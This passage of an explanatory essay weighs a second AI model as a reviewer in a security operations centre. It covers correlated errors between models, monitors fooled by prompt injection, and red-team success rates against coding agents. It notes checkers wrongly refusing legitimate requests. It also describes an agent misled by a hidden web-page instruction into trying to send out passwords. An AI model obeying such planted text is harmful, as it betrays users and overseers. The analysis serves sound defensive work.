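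If two checkers are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. A correlation of 0.56 between their errors raises that to about 4.8%, which means the second checker is also wrong in about 60% of the cases the first gets wrong.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Google models. The average was only 0.07 between leading models and small open models, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Pairing one with a leading model would reduce the rate at which both are wrong only from 4.8% to about 3.6%. If the small model made a similar share of mistakes on legitimate requests, it would also refuse about a third of them.

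Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. By a standard statistical measure, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent, assuming the people are interchangeable.

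None of these experiments involved security requests. Many of Kohli's questions were ambiguous even to people, which may have increased the shared errors. The results still give a SOC good reason not to multiply two models' error rates without testing the models together.

### One planted text for both

Models can also fail together when an attacker's text reaches both. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, accept that prompt injection can manipulate a model used as a judge. They would still use one for decisions too complicated for fixed rules, but only if the system tightly limits the model's inputs and the decisions it can make. The model would receive a few structured fields instead of whatever text the agent had read.

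Claude Code's classifier works in a similar way. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. A hidden instruction in a web page can therefore mislead the agent without reaching the classifier directly. If the agent then tries to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can block the action without identifying what caused it.

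Having a second AI review requests works well in a SOC when the request itself reveals the problem, such as a request to disable an account that the alert never mentioned. It works badly for closing alerts, because to judge whether a login was legitimate, the second AI has to examine evidence that includes text the attacker wrote. The SOC could give the second AI only travel records, staff lists and login times, but the AI might then miss an attack that is visible only in the raw log.

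Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, measured how well automatic review resists hidden instructions. It tried 72 attacks ten times each against several programming agents. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it ran without restrictions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and 5.83% of the time in Codex's automatic review mode. The review mode stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated that mode. Against the newest Claude models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without automatic mode and none succeeded with it, so the test provides little evidence of how much Claude Code's classifier added.

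A second AI is most useful where human review costs more than it saves. Suppose an automated check costs two cents and catches half of the malicious requests to close minor alerts. By the earlier figures, each check is worth 25 cents. A person could review the requests that the check refuses. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a person would have two or three legitimate requests to review out of every 600 a day.

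Both the second AI and a human should review a serious alert or a permanent change. The human should decide before seeing the second AI's verdict, because two models agreeing on a false story would probably be more persuasive than one.
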